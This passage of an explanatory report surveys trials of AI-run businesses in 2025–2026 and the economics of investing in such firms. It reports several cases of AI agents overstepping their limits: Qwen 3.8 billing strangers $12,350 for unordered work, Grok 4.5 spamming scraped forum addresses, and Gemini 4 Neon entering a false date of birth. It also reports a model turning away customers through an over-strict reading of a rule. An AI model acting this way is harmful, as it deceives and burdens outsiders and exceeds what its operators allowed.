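The model, the tools and the instructions all changed between the phases, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Customers' behaviour also changed, because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic's trial had no comparable shop with a human manager, so it cannot show whether a person would have made more money. In a less friendly test at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

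### Simulated vending machines

Simulations are cheaper and easier to repeat than trials in real shops. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which Andon Labs developed before Project Vend, tested whether an AI system could manage a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each step was easy, but performance often deteriorated over a run. The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, beat a human baseline in some runs, though their results varied more than a person's would have.

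Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The AI starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends if the AI fails to pay the $2 daily fee for its site for more than ten days in a row. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. The best models worked steadily all year and found good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers.

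Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that amount. The best AI score had been rising by $822 a month, and at that rate AI would need almost five more years to catch up. This projection is rough, because a single new model could add several months' worth of progress at once, and because the $63,000 is an estimate of what good play could achieve rather than a human player's actual score.

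In another version, several AI agents run machines at the same location. They can cooperate and trade, but competition leads to price wars. This supports the earlier suspicion that AI-run firms would earn less once they competed mainly with each other.

By October 2026 researchers had built at least five more simulations of this kind. *AutoVend* (2026) lists four of online shops and one of a supermarket. The paper also warns that a final bank balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded.

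A larger gap between Vending-Bench 2 and real business is that the benchmark's customers arrive according to a formula based on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. An AI system can lose some of them by setting a bad price, but it never has to find them, which was the hardest part of several real trials.

### Andon Market

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions, and people did physical work for a fee when an agent asked. In 2026 the company moved on to shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with other agents under it for purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by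 telephone and made the offers. That café was probably the one in Stockholm, where Andon Labs gave an AI agent a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared after only a few weeks of trading, which is too early to judge whether the café is a success.

The shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, has a longer record. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

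Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reported that the AI-run shop had just under $62,000 left after about four months. It had sold 800 items for about $25,000, while the computing power to run the AI had cost about $26,000. Management alone had therefore cost more than the shop took in, before any spending on stock, wages or rent. At that rate the AI would cost about $78,000 a year, which is probably close to what a human shop manager in San Francisco would earn. Some of the money spent may have gone into stock that was still unsold, so the loss could be smaller than the fall in cash.

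Luna planned to leave goods unlabelled and have customers ask for each price by telephone. The human staff labelled the goods anyway, although Luna still set the prices. Months after opening, the shop had no permit for its awning or its sign, and one employee thought a human manager would have got the permits much sooner. However, Luna made room for local artists and traders to sell their work, and negotiated the terms with them.

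In August 2026 newspapers reported that the AI, Luna, had dismissed a worker, though Luna had recommended the dismissal and people at Andon Labs had reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had given several warnings before recommending dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and somebody had to remind it. The firm Patel imagines, made up of copies that learn from everything, would need a much better memory than Luna's.

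### Starting a business from nothing

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests AI agents, gave an AI model even more freedom. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model took over a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350, a computer, an email account and instructions to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66 but made no new sales, and the total loss was $447. The model made some useful changes to the app but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

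Bottleneck Labs then ran a larger trial, which it reported in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026). It gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, apart from $5 that one model had paid itself. Together they had spent about $360 of their capital, and running them had cost about $2,800. Their advertisements and messages had brought in 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. Almost all the models chose to wait most of the time, and one did nothing for more than 40 hours in a row.

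Two of the models caused trouble for other people. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered paid reviews of computer code. When email providers limited how many messages it could send, it used invoices to reach people instead, billing strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had never ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, collected the addresses of people who had advertised for work on a public forum and repeatedly sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. Bottleneck Labs stopped both models and cancelled the invoices.

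Rule-breaking earned nothing in this trial, although Hendrycks expected it to be profitable where detection is poor. The trial is a weak test of his claim because Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices before anybody could find out how many people would have paid.

The trial was also very short. Most people with $300 and a new business idea would probably have no revenue after three days either, and Bottleneck Labs did not give people the same task. The trial is better evidence about how the models behave under pressure than about how they compare with human founders.

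### Fifteen more start-ups

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a more careful trial, in which AI models devised and ran 15 real businesses. *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's sales and losses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

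| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing ranked first because it spent the least. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Claude Fable 5.2 found two products that people wanted, energy reports for builders who needed permits and printed programmes for funerals, but it spent too much on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon needed the least help from people, though it twice entered a false date of birth to open an account.

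Claude Fable's result was closer to success than the average loss suggests. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, leaving a combined loss of about $69. This estimate assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, and it excludes the cost of computing power, which Andon Labs did not report. Still, the difference between a clear loss and roughly breaking even was due to one skill, turning clicks into sales, which AI systems could plausibly learn.

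### Taking over existing businesses

Skyfall AI, a company in San Francisco, decided to buy small businesses and let its software run them, rather than launch start-ups, because established businesses already have customers. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the company's plan in July was to spend up to $1 million on one business and double its revenue within six months. People would keep only legal duties, such as opening bank accounts and filing taxes.

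By November the company had bought three small digital businesses. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of AI agents. It builds a model of how customers, revenue and costs affect each other, uses the model to predict the effect of a decision, and revises it when the prediction turns out wrong. A separate program checks each action against the owner's rules before the system takes it. The program lets the action go ahead, notifies the owner, waits for approval or blocks the action, depending on the kind of decision, its cost and its effect on customers. For example, an owner might let the system issue refunds of up to $30 by itself but hold back larger ones.

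The system can also change its own working methods. During an update to one company's website, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to complete it. The system responded by assigning a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. Patel's firm of copies would presumably need a similar arrangement, since a shared design does not by itself determine which copy should act.

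Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one of the three had risen by 127.7%. Another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. These are the best results of any trial so far, but they come from the company that makes the system. They also have several weaknesses:

- They are for revenue, so they do not show whether either business made a profit after advertising and computing costs.
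- The announcement by Skyfall AI keeps the businesses anonymous and does not give their size. A rise from $400 to $911 a month would be as large in percentage terms as one from $40,000 to $91,100.
- The 127.7% rise took place over a quarter, while the software had been in charge for just over two months, so part of the rise may have come earlier.
- A new human owner with money to invest might have done as well.

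The second business's revenue had been falling for five years when Skyfall bought it. The company reports that revenue has stabilised and new customers have arrived, so the 3% shortfall understates the result. But a business at a low point often recovers a little whoever runs it.

A human owner also sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, which is more human involvement than the July plan described. The three businesses are therefore close to the stage at which AI decides and people can veto. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. If it bought ten similar businesses and randomly assigned half to human managers, it could compare the results of AI and human management, which none of these trials has done.

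In late 2025 the company published a comparison of this kind, using a game that simulates an amusement park. It found that human players ran the park several times better than the leading AI agents.

### What the live trials have in common

None of the live trials had a matched group of human-run businesses. Most of the figures also come from companies that sell the AI model or a system for running businesses with it.

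| Trial | Length | What people did | Result | Did the source sell the AI or the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, first phase | About a month | Restocked, acted as wholesaler | Loss | Yes |
| Anthropic's shops, second phase | Several months | Restocked, approved purchases, corrected mistakes | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Yes |
| Andon Market | About four months | Served customers, reviewed a dismissal | Cash down by about $38,000 | Yes |
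| Bottleneck Labs' seven start-ups | 72 hours | Stopped two of the models | No revenue, about $3,160 spent | It made none of the models |
| Andon Labs' 15 start-ups | 77 hours | Gave little help | $2,742 lost before computing costs | Yes |
| Skyfall AI's three acquisitions | Over two months for two, a week for the third | Set the direction, approved major decisions | One up 127.7% in revenue, one down 3%, one too new | Yes |

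Sellers have less reason to invent failures than successes, so their reports of failure are more trustworthy. Anthropic and Andon Labs published many embarrassing details, so their reported losses are probably real. Skyfall's reported growth needs independent confirmation.

On this evidence, AI-run firms did not yet have the growth advantage they would need to displace human-run firms through selection. Most were shrinking, and their share of business capital would have fallen if investors had not kept funding experiments. The two with the best results, Anthropic's second phase and Skyfall's acquisitions, kept people involved in important decisions. That fits the view that incumbents will gradually hand over decisions better than the view that fully automated start-ups will quickly replace them.

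The trials do not test Patel's argument directly. He described large companies with thousands of cooperating AI copies, whereas each trial used one agent or a small team in a business that one competent person could have managed. A corner shop has little to gain from being directed centrally without loss of information. The results therefore count against the claim that AI could already run a business better than people do, but they are much weaker evidence about a company the size of Google with AI systems that can do all its work.

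### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents have improved much faster at finishing jobs that somebody else has defined. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. It measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, a comparison that was not built into the business trials.

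The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic sells the top-scoring model, but this conflict of interest is unlikely to explain such a large increase, since even the two weaker models scored about eight times as high as the best agent a year earlier.

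In the month that Claude Fable scored 41.3%, Andon Labs put it in charge of five businesses, and it lost money on all of them. A freelancer in the index starts with a description of the job and a client who already wants the result, whereas someone who runs a business has to work out what people want, find customers and decide how much to spend on reaching them. All seven models in Bottleneck Labs' trial could build a website, but hardly anyone visited the sites.

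If AI continues to improve at defined projects before it learns to run a business, existing firms will have the most to gain. They already have customers, and their managers can divide the work into projects and check the results. Automation would then move from the bottom of an organisation to the top, as *Intelligence Curse* predicted. But the same figures show how quickly such results can go out of date, so the failures of 2026 are not a reliable guide to what AI will be able to do later. In October 2025 the index correctly showed that AI could do almost no freelance work, and 13 months later that finding was badly out of date.

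### Ordinary firms that use AI

Anthropic is an established firm that has automated heavily while people remain in charge. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff ran for about six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring than before.

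Human attention had become the main limit on what the agents could achieve. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now emphasised judgement more and technical expertise less.

This can support either side of the argument about delegation. People were still the scarce resource at a company with some of the best AI in the world, so it had good reason to keep them and pay them well. But if reading AI output slows a firm down, the firm can speed up by reading less of it, which is the same reason the directors in Critch's scenario stopped meeting.

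Wilmers and colleagues work for a company that sells the agents, and they did not study a similar firm that did not use agents. Growing demand for Anthropic's products could also have raised sales per salesperson, whatever tools the sales staff used.

Most businesses are much less automated. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 article in Fortune, reports US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. "Use" covers anything from a chatbot that drafts letters to software that sets prices, so the number of firms in which AI makes the main decisions must be far smaller.

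In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same proportion as before. This is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for AI use because the two surveys cover different companies. The flat result is some evidence against the view that firms already face strong pressure to automate. However, companies could need AI to survive and still report no effect on profit if their competitors had adopted the same tools and passed the savings on to customers.

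Market share is a better test, because displacement means some firms grow at the expense of others. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, studied American firms in the 2010s and measured their investment in AI by the number of employees with AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by developing new products. To check whether firms that were going to grow anyway had simply invested more in AI, they used differences in how easily firms could recruit AI graduates from nearby or connected universities, and the result held.

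The growth was mostly among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This gives some support to the idea that firms that use AI heavily take business from their rivals. But the AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions for human managers, and the firms that gained from it hired more people. A similar study of the 2020s would need to separate firms that use AI for many tasks from firms that let it make their main decisions, which surveys of AI use do not usually do.

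## Whether investing in AI-run firms weakens human-run rivals

Most of the AI-run businesses in the trials of 2025 and 2026 lost money and kept going only because somebody paid for the experiment. If AI-run firms are to displace human-run ones, investors will probably have to support them through a similar stage. A saver who buys shares in them to keep a stake in the future economy might therefore help bring about the loss of control that worries her. How much she contributes to it depends on the kind of investment she makes.

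### Where the money goes

A company that issues new shares or takes out a loan can spend the money on equipment, staff or lower prices. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner rather than the company.

Both the company and existing shareholders sold shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering in November 2026 was for 980 million shares at $83 each. The company sold about 956 million of them, while existing shareholders sold the other 24 million and kept the proceeds. The banks that arranged the sale also used an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, as Anthropic announced when the sale closed. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion in total, of which about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin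 tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026).

Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97 (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). People who had bought at the offer price gained almost $16 billion on paper, none of which went to Anthropic.

Some new money only replaces funding a company could already count on. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, but that the purchase reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google by half, to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock and will get some of that money back when Anthropic pays for the equipment.

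Trading in existing shares still matters because it sets the price at which a company can issue new ones. At half the price, Anthropic would have had to sell 2.2 billion shares instead of 1.1 billion to raise the same amount, leaving its earlier owners with a smaller part of the company. When investors are keen to hold a company's shares, they pay more for them and accept a lower return. The return they require is the company's cost of capital, and when it falls, projects that were too expensive become worthwhile.

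### How cheap capital could take a rival's customers

Suppose two delivery companies are equally efficient, but AI runs one and people run the other. Each needs $100 million of vans and depots to deliver 10 million parcels a year, and each spends $8 a parcel on everything else. Investors in the human-run firm require a return of 10%, or $1 a parcel, so the firm has to charge $9. Investors in the AI-run firm accept 6%, perhaps because they expect it to grow, so it can charge $8.60. If customers care only about price, the human-run firm will lose them even though it is just as efficient as its rival.

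Investors can also fund prices below cost. With $50 million of new money, the AI-run firm could lose a dollar on every parcel for five years, a much larger advantage than the 40 cents it gets from cheap capital. But the money would have to come through new shares or loans, because when investors buy existing shares, their money goes to the sellers rather than the firm.

The advantage is smaller if the business needs little capital. An accountancy firm with the same sales but only $5 million of equipment would save 2 cents, compared with the delivery firm's 40 cents. The AI-run firm might also keep charging $9 and give the saving to its shareholders, and then the rival would keep its customers.

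Capital does not help a firm that has nothing useful to spend it on. Bottleneck Labs' seven start-ups found no customers and left most of their money unspent, so ten times as much would probably have made little difference.

The human-run firm could also adopt AI. Suppose AI management saves the AI-run firm a further 50 cents a parcel, so that it can charge $8.10. If the human-run firm buys the same software and its investors then accept 6% as well, the two prices are equal again and no customers move. The human-run firm survives, but the investors in the AI-run firm may have pressured its managers to let AI make their decisions. People stay in charge if the managers can get the same savings by using the software only for advice.

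### What a refusal to invest changes

The best evidence on whether investors can hold back a type of company by avoiding its shares comes from ethical investment. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, studied investors who refuse to hold "dirty" companies, which do social or environmental harm. When these investors sell their shares, the companies lose no money. Selling can change how a company behaves only if the new owners vote differently or if the fall in the share price raises the company's cost of capital. The new owners are unlikely to be more demanding, since the people who cared most have just sold.

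To estimate the effect on the cost of capital, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides on the same research, use an approximate formula:

change in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset. V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by ethical investors who refuse to own those companies, and ρ is the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of other companies. If ρ is close to 1, the two kinds of share rise and fall together, so other investors can swap one for the other with almost no extra risk. They need only a tiny discount to buy what the ethical investors sell.

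With American data (a risk premium of 6%, V of 27%, γ of 2% and ρ of 0.93), the formula gives a change of about 0.0044 percentage points. For the delivery company, that would be less than a twentieth of a cent per parcel. Even at the highest estimate of ethical investment, a third of the market, the cost would be about one cent per parcel.

Evidence from share prices is consistent with this. Berk and van Binsbergen looked at companies that joined or left the index tracked by the largest ethical index fund. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero.

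However, if AI-run firms took business from human-run ones, their shares would tend to do well when other shares did badly, and ρ could be much lower than 0.93. The table applies the formula to this case, with V still at 27% and the same volatility for both kinds of share.

| Fraction of investors' wealth that refuses | Rise in cost of capital if ρ is 0.93 | Rise if ρ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 points | 0.03 points |
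| 20% | 0.05 points | 0.41 points |
| 33% | 0.11 points | 0.80 points |
| 50% | 0.22 points | 1.6 points |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that ethical investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. If the boycotted firms' shares were uncorrelated with the rest of the market, ethical investors holding about 38% could raise those firms' cost of capital by one percentage point. A boycott of AI-run firms could therefore work better than one of oil companies, but it would still need more than a third of all investors by wealth.

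Funding a firm directly is different from buying its shares. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that an investor who refuses to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of others will fund it, but an investor who funds an unprofitable project enables work that otherwise would not happen. By this reasoning, the few people who pay for loss-making AI-run start-ups in 2026 have far more influence over whether such firms succeed than the millions who might later buy shares in successful ones. The same reasoning applies to anyone who supports a human-run firm that is no longer profitable.

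The claim that other investors will replace those who refuse is less certain for start-ups than for large listed companies. Only a few venture capital funds may understand a new kind of firm well enough to back it, and if half of them refused, they could delay it for years.

In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk recommended buying shares in dirty companies rather than divesting, and using the votes to change their policies. These companies make up about 18% of all stocks by one measure, but far fewer than 18% of investors could change their policies, because replacing the management often takes less than a majority stake. People who wanted AI-run firms to keep humans in charge could try the same approach if the shares carried votes that counted.

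### The investors' collective problem

Suppose a thousand investors have $100,000 each. AI-run firms return 10% a year and human-run firms 6%, so an investor who moves her money from human-run to AI-run firms earns an extra $4,000 a year. Suppose her move also weakens institutions the investors would rather keep, which harms each of the thousand by $10 a year. She gains $4,000 and bears only $10 of the harm, so she is better off switching whatever the others do. But if everyone switches, each investor gains $4,000 and suffers $10,000 of harm.

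This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one that leads firms to automate too much in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but only if the harm from each switch is large enough. If each switch cost every investor only $3, they would all be $1,000 better off after everyone had switched. Nobody has estimated the harm, and investors who value cheap goods and medical progress more than human control might see no problem.

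Two features of the cost-of-capital formula make the dilemma harder to escape. The first people to join a boycott achieve the least. With the American data, increasing the fraction who refuse from 2% to 3% raises the cost of capital by about 0.002 points, compared with nearly 0.06 points for an increase from 80% to 81%. Anyone who ignores the boycott also earns more, because a higher cost of capital for the company means a higher return for its remaining shareholders.

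People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to buy shares in AI-run firms. A translator, for example, could hold them as insurance, since they should do well if AI replaces her. This is sensible for her but makes the collective problem worse.

Most savers who use index funds don't decide whether to invest in AI-run firms. An index fund typically holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value. If AI-run firms made up 10% of the index, $100 of each new $1,000 would go into their shares. If they grew to half of the index, $500 would, without anyone having to decide that this was a good idea. By the early 2020s, index funds and similar exchange-traded funds had grown from $500 billion to $12 trillion, according to Berk and van Binsbergen.

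An index fund mostly buys existing shares, so it provides firms with little direct funding. It has a larger effect on savers' incentives. If a fund owns 5% of an AI-run firm and 5% of its human-run rival, its investors lose nothing when a million dollars of profit moves from the rival to the AI-run firm, and they gain if the AI-run firm can do the same work more cheaply. Because savers own part of whichever firm wins, the fund protects their wealth but also removes their financial reason to care whether people run that firm.

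Her protection is incomplete because the fund cannot buy a private company. Private investors bought into Anthropic in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts its IPO valuation at $1.5 trillion. This supports Beren's point that much of the growth in a new industry goes to people who can buy before the public does.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

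Alchian argued that competition selects profitable firms, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. Markets might select among investors in a similar way. An investor who forecasts well buys underpriced assets, gets richer, and gains more influence on prices. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a two-outcome example that fits the choice about AI-run firms. Suppose AI-run firms have a 60% chance of outperforming human-run firms in any year. People who back AI-run firms know this, while people who decline to back them think the chance is 40%. The two groups start with equal wealth, and each divides its money between the two outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. A claim that pays $1 if AI-run firms do better then costs the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 50 cents at first.

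If AI-run firms do better in the first year, the backers turn each dollar into $1.20 and the decliners turn theirs into 80 cents. If human-run firms do better, the opposite happens. After ten years in which AI-run firms did better six times, the backers own 69% of the wealth. After 50 years in which AI-run firms did better 30 times, they own 98%. The price also moves towards the backers' opinion as they get richer, which makes it easier for AI-run firms to raise money.

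Three results show when this works. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that, if everyone saves by the same rule, all wealth eventually goes to people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as the backers do here. If nobody invests this way, the most accurate forecasters may not end up with the wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let people choose how much to save, and found that accurate forecasters do drive out the others as long as everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that only patience and the accuracy of beliefs decide who survives in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible outcome.

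*The Market Organism* combines the two in a survival index:

s = ln β − I

β is an investor's discount factor, the weight she gives to spending next year compared with spending now. In the example, it is also the fraction of her wealth that she keeps invested each year. The term I measures how far her beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are exactly right. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses all of her share.

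In the example, I is zero for the backers and about 0.08 for the decliners. The table shows that, with typical luck, patience can make up for an error of that size.

| Decliners' estimate (truth is 60%) | Wealth kept invested each year | Backers' share after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Both groups keep 98% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | Backers keep 90%, decliners 98% | 49% | 45% |
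| 55% | Both groups keep 98% | 51% | 56% |

In the middle row, the decliners are badly wrong about AI-run firms but slowly take over the market because they spend less. In the bottom row, they are only slightly wrong, and selection has had little effect after half a century. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that selection was also "excessively slow" in a more realistic model, and that even small differences in people's preferences could let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate.

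These results favour investors who are right about returns at the prices they pay, whether or not they back AI-run firms. If the true chance in the example were 40%, those who declined would end up with nearly everything. An AI-run firm can grow quickly and still be a poor investment if enthusiasts have already bid its shares up too far.

An investor's motives do not affect how fast she loses wealth. Someone who knows that the chance is 60% but refuses on principle to back AI-run firms may hold the same portfolio as someone who thinks it is 40%, and if so she will lose wealth at the same rate. Her loss also affects others, because a firm that does not maximise profits depends on the fate of the investors who support it, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*. If the people who support human-run firms on principle keep getting poorer, those firms will eventually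 run out of supporters. These investors could slow this by saving more than everyone else.

The highest possible index is zero, for an investor with perfectly accurate beliefs who never spends anything. No person can live without spending, but a well-informed AI system with its own property might come close. This makes *Dos Capital*'s warning about such systems more precise, since they would not need better judgement than people to own almost everything in the end.

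Real markets are incomplete, so the results can fail. For example, nobody sells a contract that pays out if people lose influence over the state. Blume and Easley describe one way mistaken investors can win. Optimists push the price of an asset so high that accurate investors reasonably choose to save less and spend more now, so their wealth shrinks while the optimists' grows. Excessive enthusiasm for AI shares could similarly leave the enthusiasts owning a larger part of the economy than more careful people.

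The general result also assumes that total consumption has a fixed upper limit. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give an example in which rapid growth lets the investor with the lower index end up with everything, because her willingness to put off consumption differs from other people's. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, conclude that the hypothesis holds if either total resources or people's relative aversion to risk has a limit, but not much more generally. The theorems are therefore least dependable in the fast-growing economy that Hanson and the advocates of yielding early had in mind.

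*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) finds that mistaken investors can significantly affect prices even after their wealth has become negligible. AI-run firms could therefore raise capital cheaply for some time after their most enthusiastic backers had lost most of their money.

*Market Competition and Selection* describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners choose how much of a firm's earnings to reinvest and how much to take as dividends. A firm that maximises the value of its expected dividends keeps so little in reserve that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that holds more back could survive indefinitely. Competition could therefore favour firms that pay their owners less than the owners would like. Paying out less would be easier for an AI-run firm whose shareholders had no say over dividends.

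If people disagree about AI and bet heavily on their opinions, some of them will lose most of what they own. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits, may be preferable. Such limits would slow the movement of wealth towards whoever turned out to be right about AI-run firms.

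### Money and votes in 2026

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly connected with AI. This is Bloomberg's count, reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. It includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is much larger than what the companies will spend in any one year. By comparison, Skyfall AI's budget for more AI-run start-ups was $2 million.

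People run all five of these companies, as well as AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost all the money in the AI boom has therefore gone to human-run firms that build AI or rent out computing power, and very little to AI-run firms. This investment could still weaken other human-run firms indirectly. Data centres compete with them for electricity, chips and loans, which may raise their costs. Better AI also makes handing decisions to AI more attractive. But human-run firms can buy the same AI as AI-run firms, so an investor in an AI developer may be strengthening both.

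Large technology companies used to pay for most of their expansion from profits, so outside investors had little opportunity to slow it. In 2026, spending on expansion pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more cash than their operations brought in. They had to use their reserves or raise money from outside. This gave lenders and buyers of new shares some influence over the pace of expansion, but only if many of them acted together.

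The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November that year, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. A company whose shares have fallen by a quarter must issue a third more of them to raise the same amount. Changing opinions about profit can therefore affect a company's access to capital far more than any boycott Berk and van Binsbergen consider realistic.

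Investors still funded Anthropic after the fall on 5 November. Two weeks later, its shares sold above the price range it had expected. The IPO and a simultaneous private share sale raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), although the valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

The buyers received almost no control in return. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock in the company's October filing. The four main ones divide profits and votes as follows:

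| Class | Who holds it | Claim to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

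The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company in total. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, has no such limit.

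Anthropic's separation of cash-flow rights from control rights is unusually complete, but other companies also separate the two. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Large investors have opposed such structures for years but still buy the shares. Technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The structure may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control. Either way, an investor who insisted on voting rights would have missed some of the best returns, which is another example of the same collective problem.

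The structure keeps power with humans, though not with public shareholders. It could even help keep people in charge, because directors whom shareholders cannot dismiss can turn down a profitable step they consider dangerous. But it also makes Berk's advice to buy shares and vote unworkable. If Anthropic's directors decided to let AI make the company's main decisions, public shareholders who objected could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or replace the majority of the board that the trust elects.

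## Law and government as defenders of human institutions, 2014 to 2026

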